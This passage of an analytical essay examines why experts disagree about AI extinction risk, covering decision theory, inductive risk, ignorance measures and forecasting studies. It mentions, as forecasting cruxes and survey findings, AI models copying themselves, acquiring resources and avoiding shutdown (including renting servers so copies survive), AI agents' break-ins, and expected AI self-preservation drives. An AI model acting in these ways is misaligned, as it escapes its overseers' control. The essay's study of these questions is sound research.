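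The same problem arises when two people rank hazards differently. The invented pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people, an expected loss of 10,000 deaths. An economist ranks extinction from AI below it because she puts the yearly probability of extinction at one in a million and counts only the 8 billion people now alive, which gives 8,000 expected deaths. Her colleague ranks extinction first. He might think it is ten times as likely as she does, which gives 80,000 expected deaths. Or he might accept her probability but also count the 30 billion future people in Geruso and Spears's projection, which gives 38,000. Comparing their evidence about AI could help if they disagree about the probability, but not if they disagree about whether to count future people.

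A longer list of hazards doesn't solve this, because each new hazard adds another unknown probability and another unknown loss.

### What choices reveal about beliefs

Decision theorists have studied a more general version of this problem since the 1950s, to infer people's beliefs from their choices. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's choices meet certain consistency conditions, they choose as if maximizing expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Roughly, if you prefer a bet that pays $100 for rain tomorrow to one that pays $100 for dry weather, you must think rain is more likely.

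This inference assumes that $100 is worth as much to you on a wet day as on a dry one. Utility is state-dependent if the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which you receive it. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband has been paralyzed by a disease. Insurance that costs $10,000 would pay her $100,000 if he does not recover, and she is indifferent between buying it and not buying it. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 percent chance of recovering, because a 90 percent chance of losing $10,000 balances a 10 percent chance of gaining $90,000. But if she would value each dollar 81 times as much with a healthy husband, the same indifference means she thinks he has only a 10 percent chance.

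The general result follows from the way expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities. Let p(s) be the probability of a state s and u(s, x) the utility of receiving x in that state. For any other set of probabilities q that gives every state some chance,

p(s) × u(s, x) = q(s) × [u(s, x) × p(s)/q(s)].

A person with probabilities q and the utilities in the square brackets would therefore make the same choices as a person with probabilities p and utilities u, so we could never tell them apart by watching more of their choices.

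Savage's conditions do not rule this out. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-Dependent Utilities* that the probability is unique only once we have decided which outcomes have constant value. Suppose a trader is indifferent between winning a dollar if the exchange rate ends the year at 100 yen to the dollar and winning a dollar if it ends at 150. Her choices fit two different combinations of probabilities and values. If a dollar has constant value, she considers the two rates equally likely. If a yen has constant value, her dollar is worth 100 units at one rate and 150 at the other, so she must think the 100-yen rate is one and a half times as likely as the 150-yen rate.

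The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), using the case of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) makes the husband a surgeon whose wife wants his expert opinion. He thinks she has an even chance of surviving. If he would enjoy money half as much after her death, his bets would still meet all of Savage's conditions, but an observer would wrongly conclude from them that he gives her a two-thirds chance. She might agree to the operation because of that mistake.

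Savage answered by describing the prizes more fully, so that "$50 and the operation has failed" is a different prize from "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Baccelli objects that the theory would then require preferences about impossible options, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation has failed. Savage conceded that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

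### Can anyone bet on extinction?

Extinction is the hardest case for this approach. A ticket that pays $1 million if humanity dies out is worthless both to someone who thinks extinction is impossible and to someone who thinks it is 90 percent likely, since neither could collect. Baccelli describes a similar case in which the husband would be so devastated by his wife's death that no prize would matter to him. His bets would still meet Savage's conditions, and the observer would conclude that he thinks she cannot die.

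*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* gives a more careful theorem, in which the probabilities are unique only within the set of states where a person prefers some prizes to others. Extinction falls outside that set, at least for prizes a person must be alive to enjoy.

Paying forecasters for accuracy fails for the same reason. Tsakas shows that a forecaster who is paid according to her Brier score and wants to maximize her expected utility will report her true odds multiplied by the value of money to her if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't. The woman who gives her husband a 10 percent chance of recovering has true odds of 1 to 9. If money is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers, she will report odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent. Money is worth nothing after extinction, so a forecaster who cared only about the payment would report a zero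 probability of extinction, whatever she believed.

One remedy is to pay the pessimist in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky can spend the money before any catastrophe, and Caplan is repaid only if both are alive to settle the bet.

But paying back double after 13 years is the same as borrowing at about 5.5 percent interest above inflation. Someone who can borrow more cheaply from a bank should do that instead, however likely extinction seems, because extinction would also prevent the bank from collecting. Someone who can borrow only at a higher rate has reason to accept the bet even if extinction seems impossible. Whether a person accepts therefore depends on the interest rate available to them as well as on their beliefs. It also depends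 on how much money will be worth to survivors. If AI makes everyone rich by 2030, paying back $200 will hardly hurt, so an optimist about AI might accept too.

A prepaid bet may be a good way to find out whether someone who claims a 50 percent chance of doom is serious, but it can't distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. On a ten-year bet with $100 paid in advance, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction should raise the repayment by about 10 cents, as much as a rise of 0.01 percentage points in the yearly interest rate would.

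Researchers can also reward forecasters for agreeing with other forecasters, for example by paying those who come closest to the median answer of a separate group. This lets them pay forecasters within weeks. They hope the best way to predict other careful people's answers is to examine the evidence carefully. But a forecaster who believes the probability is 10 percent and expects the median to be 1 percent will do best by answering 1 percent. If all the forecasters expect the others to say 1 percent, they may all say it while privately believing something else. The method may encourage careful work, but it is badly suited to studying disagreement because it rewards forecasters for hiding it.

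### Ways around the problem

Tsakas proposes asking about something related to the event, called a proxy, that the person has no other reason to care about. Suppose the paralyzed man joins a drug trial in which he has a 50 percent chance of receiving the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which one he received, so ordinary bets can reveal her beliefs about that. She says there is an 80 percent chance that he received the drug if he recovers, and a 40 percent chance if he doesn't. Let x be her probability that he recovers. The known chance of 50 percent requires

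0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5,

so x = 0.25. Of that 25 percent, a fifth, or 5 percentage points, comes from cases where he recovers on the placebo. Since he has a 50 percent chance of getting the placebo, she must think his chance of recovering without the drug is 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 10 percent.

This method is a clever solution for events that leave people alive to settle a bet. In principle, it could work for an AI-assisted pandemic that killed 10 million people, since nearly every forecaster would survive. But it needs a separate bet for each possible state that pays off if that state occurs, so it cannot work for extinction.

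The economist Jacques Drèze's *Espérance morale avec risque moral* takes a different approach by also considering situations where people can influence what happens. We can learn something about how bad someone thinks extinction is from what they would give up to make it less likely, but we also need to know how much they think their sacrifice would help. A donor who gives $2,000 to an AI safety charity may believe that extinction would be astronomically bad, or that the charity is unusually effective. In later work, Baccelli argues that people's influence over events is not, in general, enough to identify their beliefs.

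A more promising method is to ask people to imagine that the probabilities are fixed. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) combines a person's actual preferences with those they would have under hypothetical probabilities. We might ask the economist whether she would rather face a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction or a 1 in 10 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Her own estimates don't matter, so her answer depends on how bad she thinks each outcome is and on her attitude to risk.

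*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) found that the 1983 system relies on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities and so does not guarantee a unique probability, but that a related system by Karni and Schmeidler does. Baccelli sees a deeper problem with all such methods. People act on the beliefs they have, so nobody chooses between one set of beliefs and another. The researcher has to trust what people say they would prefer, and gives up Savage's hope of inferring beliefs from behavior alone. That seems acceptable, particularly for extinction. But if we have to rely on what people say, we might also ask them directly for their probabilities.

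### Asking people directly

Saeri and colleagues asked experts directly for probabilities and got percentages. These percentages would separate beliefs from values if they depended only on the evidence, but philosophers who study inductive risk (the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis) doubt that they do.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so scientists, like the doctors and courts Heather Douglas compares, must decide how much evidence is enough. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

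Suppose an evaluator has to describe an AI model as either dangerous or safe. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous, L the cost of wrongly calling it safe, and C the cost of wrongly calling it dangerous. Calling it dangerous has the lower expected cost if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

p > C ÷ (C + L).

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the evaluator should call the model dangerous when the probability that it is dangerous is above 50 percent. If a missed danger is 99 times worse, the threshold is 1 percent. Two evaluators who both think there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous could therefore publish opposite conclusions, and most readers would assume they disagree about the model.

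Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. He pointed out that a batch of polio vaccine might be meant for children or for animals, so no single standard of evidence would suit every use. Under his approach, both evaluators could report "10 percent", and their apparent disagreement would disappear.

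Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 10 percent has accepted another hypothesis, namely that the probability is 10 percent. Jeffrey's defenders can say that having a degree of belief is not a decision to accept anything, but publishing an estimate is a decision, and researchers have usually made many others before reaching it. In Douglas's main example, research on rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, different pathologists classified the same liver slides differently. A pathologist who thinks that missing a cancer risk is worse than a false alarm has a reason to count borderline slides as tumors.

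AI evaluators face similar choices. Suppose they ask a model for help with a pathogen in 100 test conversations, and it clearly helps in 4 and gives partial, possibly useless help in another 12. They could report a rate of 4 percent, or 16 percent if they count the partial help. They could also publish both figures, but ten such two-way choices would produce 1,024 possible estimates, and nobody would publish them all. Douglas thinks values may affect how much evidence scientists require for a claim, but may not replace evidence.

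Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities is still good, because a probability hides much less than a verdict of "safe" or "dangerous". It works best when the data leave little room for judgment. Almost every step in estimating extinction risk requires judgment, so two experts' probabilities may differ partly because they differ in which mistake they fear more.

### Ignorance behind the same number

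A probability can also fail to show how much its author knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. From those sides, they might estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, but it could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 2/3, depending on the sides they haven't seen.

Lohn calls these limits belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, here 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim, here 4/6. The gap between them is ignorance. An expert on AI can describe her view with three numbers that add up to 1: her certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), her certainty that it won't (N), and her ignorance (I). Lohn calculates the probability as C ÷ (C + N), which leaves ignorance out.

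| Invented expert | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mostly ignorant | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| Skeptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

A well-informed expert and a mostly ignorant one could both give a probability of 25 percent, and a survey of probabilities alone would not distinguish them. But the mostly ignorant expert has far more reason to pay for research, because she has much more to learn. The two could therefore want to spend money differently even if they agreed on the value of every outcome.

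The skeptical and concerned experts show the opposite pattern. Both have the same amount of evidence for a catastrophe, but their probabilities differ by a factor of 250, matching the gap between two groups in an earlier study of extinction risk. They differ in how strong they think the evidence against a catastrophe is and how much they think they don't know. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, but thinks the real groups' arguments suggest they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

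The method has its own problems. If the mostly ignorant expert split her ignorance equally between the two sides instead of leaving it out, her probability would be 0.001 + 0.498 = 0.499, about twice the 0.25 she gets under Lohn's rule. The well-informed expert's would stay at 0.25. Lohn's rule also makes the mostly ignorant expert's probability very unstable. If C rose from 0.001 to 0.002 and I fell by the same amount, it would jump from 0.25 to 0.40.

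Analysts must also choose how to combine experts' estimates. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent, higher than either expert's own, because each has some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it. If the remainders instead represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is only 3 or 4 percent, depending on how the analyst handles the conflict between the experts. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts may be worse at estimating Belief than probability because they have had less practice. Lohn also recommends asking two questions alongside the usual one, how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is, and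 these are probably more useful than the numbers.

### Is risk attitude a value?

Risk aversion can also look like pessimism. Someone who follows Buchak's theory may give the invented pandemic about twice its normal weight. Someone who multiplies probability by deaths would give it the same score if he thought the pandemic was twice as likely, or each death in it twice as bad, so the reason can't be inferred from the score alone.

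*Realism and representations in decision theory* makes a similar point about whole theories. Models with state-dependent utility and models in which people give extra weight to bad outcomes can fit the same preferences while describing different states of mind. We can learn more by asking people to choose between 50 certain deaths and a coin toss that leads to either no deaths or 100, because an unusual belief about the coin is unlikely to explain their answer.

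It is less clear whether to call this attitude a value. In standard expected utility theory, a person may be risk-averse about money because a second million dollars improves life less than the first, which is a judgment about the value of money. Under this theory, any further weight on bad outcomes is irrational because it can violate Savage's condition that a choice between two options should not depend on outcomes they share. An official who gives a pandemic extra weight must then either think that deaths in a large disaster are worse than other deaths or be making a mistake.

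Buchak disagrees. She thinks one rational person may care more about securing a tolerable minimum than about having a chance of something better, while another may prefer to take the chance. This attitude concerns how to pursue one's goals when the results are uncertain, and it is separate from beliefs about how likely an outcome is and judgments of how good it would be. Pettigrew goes further and treats risk aversion as a moral requirement, which would mean that people can have the wrong attitude to risk.

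Some apparent risk attitudes come from the wording of the question rather than from the expert's probabilities or values. If an expert's ranking reverses when the same choice is worded differently, as the majority preference did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the ranking is better evidence of the wording's effect than of the expert's views.

To understand a disagreement about AI, it is more useful to know what would change each person's mind than to settle what to call risk attitude, which philosophers may never agree on. Better evidence about pathogens could reassure a pessimist, but a risk-averse colleague might stop giving disasters extra weight only after hearing a philosophical argument or seeing an example of where her rule leads. Buchak's view fits this difference best, so it makes sense to ask about risk attitude separately from probabilities and the value of outcomes.

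## What have studies of expert disagreement about AI risk found?

In the best-known studies of expert disagreement about AI risk, participants estimated probabilities. Well-informed participants differed by a factor of 100 or more on the chance of an AI catastrophe, and weeks or months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. These studies give less information about what the participants valued, or whether they would have ranked a list of hazards differently.

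### The forecasting tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 experts on existential risk and related subjects and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about political events less than two years away. The participants made forecasts, explained them, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. They could earn money by persuading others.

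The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives median forecasts for all causes combined. The figures for AI come from AI experts and superforecasters. A catastrophe is defined as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
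| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

Despite this large gap, anyone who ranks hazards by expected deaths would put extinction from AI near the top on either estimate. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.38 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. Spread over the 78 years to 2100, that is roughly 390,000 a year, more than nine times the number of people who die on American roads each year. The experts' 3 percent works out to about 3 million a year.

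FRI measured the gap between experts and superforecasters in percentage points and found it was widest for AI and narrowest for nuclear war. But expected losses are proportional to probability, so the ratio between their estimates matters more for ranking risks, and by that measure AI is not unusual. A reader of the announcement calculated that the experts' median probability of extinction through nuclear war was 7.4 times the superforecasters', almost the same as the ratio for AI.

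People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile humanity is in general. If one person's probabilities were all eight times another's, they would rank the hazards in the same order and disagree only about how much to spend on them in total.

Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when a forecast can't be checked for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

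This combination of forecasts could also arise without bias. If someone thinks AI will become dangerous only after it far surpasses human abilities, they should expect the next few years to look ordinary. Overestimating how worried other people are is a mistake about their views, and does not show that the worry is misplaced.

The wording of a question can also change people's answers greatly. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when FRI asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An FRI employee said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it had probably influenced the tournament's participants less, since many experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a small part of such a large effect could account for an eightfold gap if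 one group was more prone to it than the other.

### Eight weeks of argument

The blogger Scott Alexander thought many of the tournament's participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions was not enough. FRI tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find what divides them. The study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

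The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the researchers running the study expected them to put the chance above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research and also paid for the study, recommended many of them. The skeptics read a series of essays on why this century may be unusually important. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarize each other's position.

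Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. People cite two pairs of medians from this study, both for this question. The concerned group gave 25 percent and the skeptics 0.10 percent at the start, and 20 percent and 0.12 percent at the end.

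The ratio between the groups' estimates therefore fell from 250 to about 167, but persuasion explains only some of the drop. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had responded to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

Estimates also varied widely within each group. The skeptics' final estimates ranged from 0.0001 percent to 2 percent, a factor of 20,000, while the concerned group's ranged from 2.4 to 55 percent. The highest skeptic estimate was closer to the lowest estimate in the concerned group than to those of most other skeptics.

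Poor understanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and the groups could summarize each other's arguments well. The project was an adversarial collaboration, and its peer-reviewed version is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Adversarial collaborations in other fields also often end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the participating scholars reported that somebody had updated their beliefs, 24 percent reported no updating, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

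### What would change their minds?

The participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. They focused on questions that would be settled by 2030, and the researchers scored each one by how much its answer could be expected to matter, so a question about a dramatic event scored low if the event almost certainly wouldn't happen.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better cruxes were with a hypothetical concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 percent. She sees a 20 percent chance of some reassuring result by 2030 that would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent. If the result does not arrive, her estimate should rise to 29.7 percent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. By their measure, learning whether the result arrives would be worth about 5 to 10 percent as much as knowing for certain whether AI will cause the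 catastrophe.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Many skeptics would worry more if this happened, and concerned participants would worry less if it didn't, since years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5 percent.

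That is a small change for one of the best questions in the study, and part of the reason is mathematical. A person's estimate today should equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. If two people agree on how likely a result is, they should expect the gap between their estimates to stay the same after they learn it, unless one result would reverse whose estimate is higher. A crux is expected to narrow the gap only if they also disagree about how likely the result is.

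In an invented example, a concerned expert puts the risk at 25 percent, a skeptic puts it at 1 percent, and both see a 30 percent chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities. If testers find them, the estimates rise to 39 and 2.4 percent. If not, they fall to 19 and 0.4 percent. The gap would be 36.6 points or 18.6 points, so the expected gap is 0.3 × 36.6 + 0.7 × 18.6 = 24 points, the same as before the testing.

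Suppose the concerned expert thinks the chance of finding them is 50 percent and would move to 35 percent if they are found and 15 if they are not, while the skeptic thinks the chance is 10 percent and would move to 5.5 or 0.5. An onlooker who puts the chance at 30 percent should expect a gap of 0.3 × 29.5 + 0.7 × 14.5 = 19 points. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often gave similar forecasts for the near future, so it is not surprising that near-term questions were expected to produce so little agreement.

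The two groups mostly wanted different evidence, so progress on one group's questions would often not change the other's views. The top cruxes, or questions most likely to change a group's views, were about how to prevent misalignment for the concerned group, and about new lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways for the skeptics. Popular topics such as AI's near-term effect on the economy were weak cruxes for both.

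Skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are closer to this kind of evidence than anything available when the study ran. But a break-in alone would not meet the conditions in the METR question, and those conditions can be read in different ways. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether "avoiding being deactivated" meant renting servers from several companies so that some copies survive, or secretly taking over a protected computing center, which would be far harder.

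Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Giving weight to peers' changes of mind could be sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. It could also mean that people adopt the views of those around them, in which case the number of experts who hold a view is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

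### The same danger at different times

The concerned and skeptical groups gave much closer estimates when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years. The question was how likely AI was to cause at least one of three outcomes: extinction, a 50 percent fall in population because AI pursued the wrong goals, or average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The median estimate was 40 percent in the concerned group and 30 percent among the skeptics.

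The thousand-year question covers a longer period and a wider range of outcomes than the original one. Another question helps separate the effects of these two differences. Asked whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, the concerned group gave 32 percent and the skeptics 1 percent. Counting catastrophes with many survivors cut the ratio between the groups' estimates to 32, but left a gap of 31 percentage points. The longer period probably explains much of the further narrowing on the thousand-year question, though that question alone also covered misery without mass death, which may have contributed.

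Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent among the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics expected that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long list of awkward tasks would still require people.

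The date is hard to interpret on its own because AI could displace humans without harming anyone. A reader of FRI's summary pointed out that people might hand over decisions to AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests. But the 405-year difference suggests that many skeptics saw roughly the same danger as their opponents and expected it much later.

How much this matters for a ranking depends on values. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a death in 2450 counts almost 160,000 times less than a death in 2045, so a skeptic who discounts would give the hazard almost no weight. A skeptic who weighs every death equally would care just as much about the later catastrophe, but might think that people in 2400 will be better placed to prevent it. Proof that work today reduces the later risk might change the mind of the second skeptic, but not the first.

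Rosenberg and colleagues traced the disagreement about AI risk this century to four expectations: how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. In forming these expectations, skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached most continents. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

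Trust in long arguments is a standard of evidence, not a belief about AI or a judgment about how bad extinction would be. It affects every forecast that rests on such arguments, which fits the tournament's finding that people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others.

### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result. The first three rows concern scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

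| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four results, assigning each one between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability. This is evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. The results aren't independent, though, because most of them happened for the same reason, which is that language models improved faster than expected. The evidence is therefore much weaker than the factor of about 65 that multiplying the four ratios would give.

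This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Accurate near-term forecasters gave neither higher nor lower estimates of existential risk than inaccurate ones. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed recent trends would continue.

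Faster progress counts against the assumption that the world changes slowly, and should make skeptics bring their dates forward. But the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI by 2100. Their low estimates rested largely on doubts that such an AI would want to harm people, could kill everyone and would meet too little resistance, and a gold medal in mathematics is not evidence about any of these. These forecasts also came from the whole tournament, not from the 22 people who later argued for eight weeks.

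### Tool or agent?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Experts in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

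On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated scored 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. Across the whole sample, 43 percent thought the risks overstated, but 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently hold both views, which is easy to forget when a debate divides people into believers and skeptics.

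Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Only 21 percent of the sample had fair or good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the argument about power-seeking that Thorstad disputes. Among experts who knew about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

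The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The 15 percent who knew about scalable oversight but trusted the off switch were about four people. The causation may also be reversed, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship program in which Field did the research, where these terms are widely known.

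Field also gave participants one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one ordinary news article for comparison. None had a clear effect on their opinions. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours reading and arguing and barely changed their views. Ignorance of the arguments may explain why some researchers have never thought about AI catastrophe, but it doesn't explain well the views of researchers who have.

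Field also cites the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in current systems, and a philosophy approach, which starts from what very advanced systems would be like. Experts in the survey's "agent" cluster were less likely to work in engineering roles, which hints at a difference between disciplines. But only about 18 people in the sample worked in industry, and their average answers on most statements were close to those of the academics.

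### Arguments on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, whose account of Yudkowsky and Andreessen appeared earlier, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to analyze what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into five types of premises: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic to find the premises where each pair first differed.

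The shares below are averages over pairs of arguments. Definitions make up the rest.

| Topic | Causes | Forecasts | Current facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40.1% | 25.7% | 19.0% | 11.1% |
| Jobs | 37.8% | 47.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| AI companionship | 42.3% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 33.4% |

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could repair the damage done by bad ones. Research could in principle help answer both questions.

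Values had a larger role in some arguments about everyday harms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but they differ on whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the labor market will correct itself. They also differ in their values, specifically on whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent help for those it harms. On companionship, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not deny that talking to an AI can make people less lonely, but he values contact with a real person more. The sample for this topic was small, so the higher share of value disagreements could be due to chance.

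People often leave their values unstated, so the models inferred missing premises from what a speaker must have assumed for the argument to make sense. Of the value premises they identified, 42.5 percent were inferred this way. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This shows that the reconstructions are reasonable readings of what the guests said, but it can't show that a guest privately holds the inferred value or was convinced by the stated argument. A company head who worries about regulation, for example, has reasons to talk about forecasts in public that are unrelated to how he reached his opinion.

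More seriously, the analysis could not detect disagreement about how to rank risks, because it compared arguments about extinction only with other arguments about extinction, and arguments about jobs only with other arguments about jobs. Suppose two guests agree on every forecast, but one thinks mass unemployment deserves more attention than a small chance of extinction and the other thinks the reverse. The method would not detect this disagreement, which is entirely about values, because neither guest disputes anything the other says about either topic.

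The same limitation weakens the main supporting evidence. Koçak, Puranam and Truong point out that the adversarial collaboration also traced disagreement to causes and forecasts, even though months of contact gave participants ample opportunity to reveal unstated values. But the participants were asked to explain why their probabilities differed, and two people can do that thoroughly without discussing how many lost jobs are as bad as one death. Both studies are good evidence that people who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe do so mostly because they expect different things to happen, but neither shows how much of the disagreement over priorities has the same source.

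### What is known about values

Some skeptics in the adversarial collaboration considered even a low probability of catastrophe serious. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent, because both were "too damn high". These two people might support much the same policies as their opponents, despite the gap between their estimates. A few remarks can't show how common this attitude was, but they are a reason not to infer a person's priorities from their probability estimate.

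Answers to Field's question about when people should build artificial general intelligence depend on both beliefs and values. Experts who answered "never" rated the statement that we can always turn AI off 1.8 on average, while those who wanted it soon rated it 3.4. Their beliefs about control may explain their preferences. But someone could also answer "never" because they think the technology would make human work pointless, or "soon" because AI might help cure a relative's disease, and the survey could not separate these reasons from a fear of extinction.

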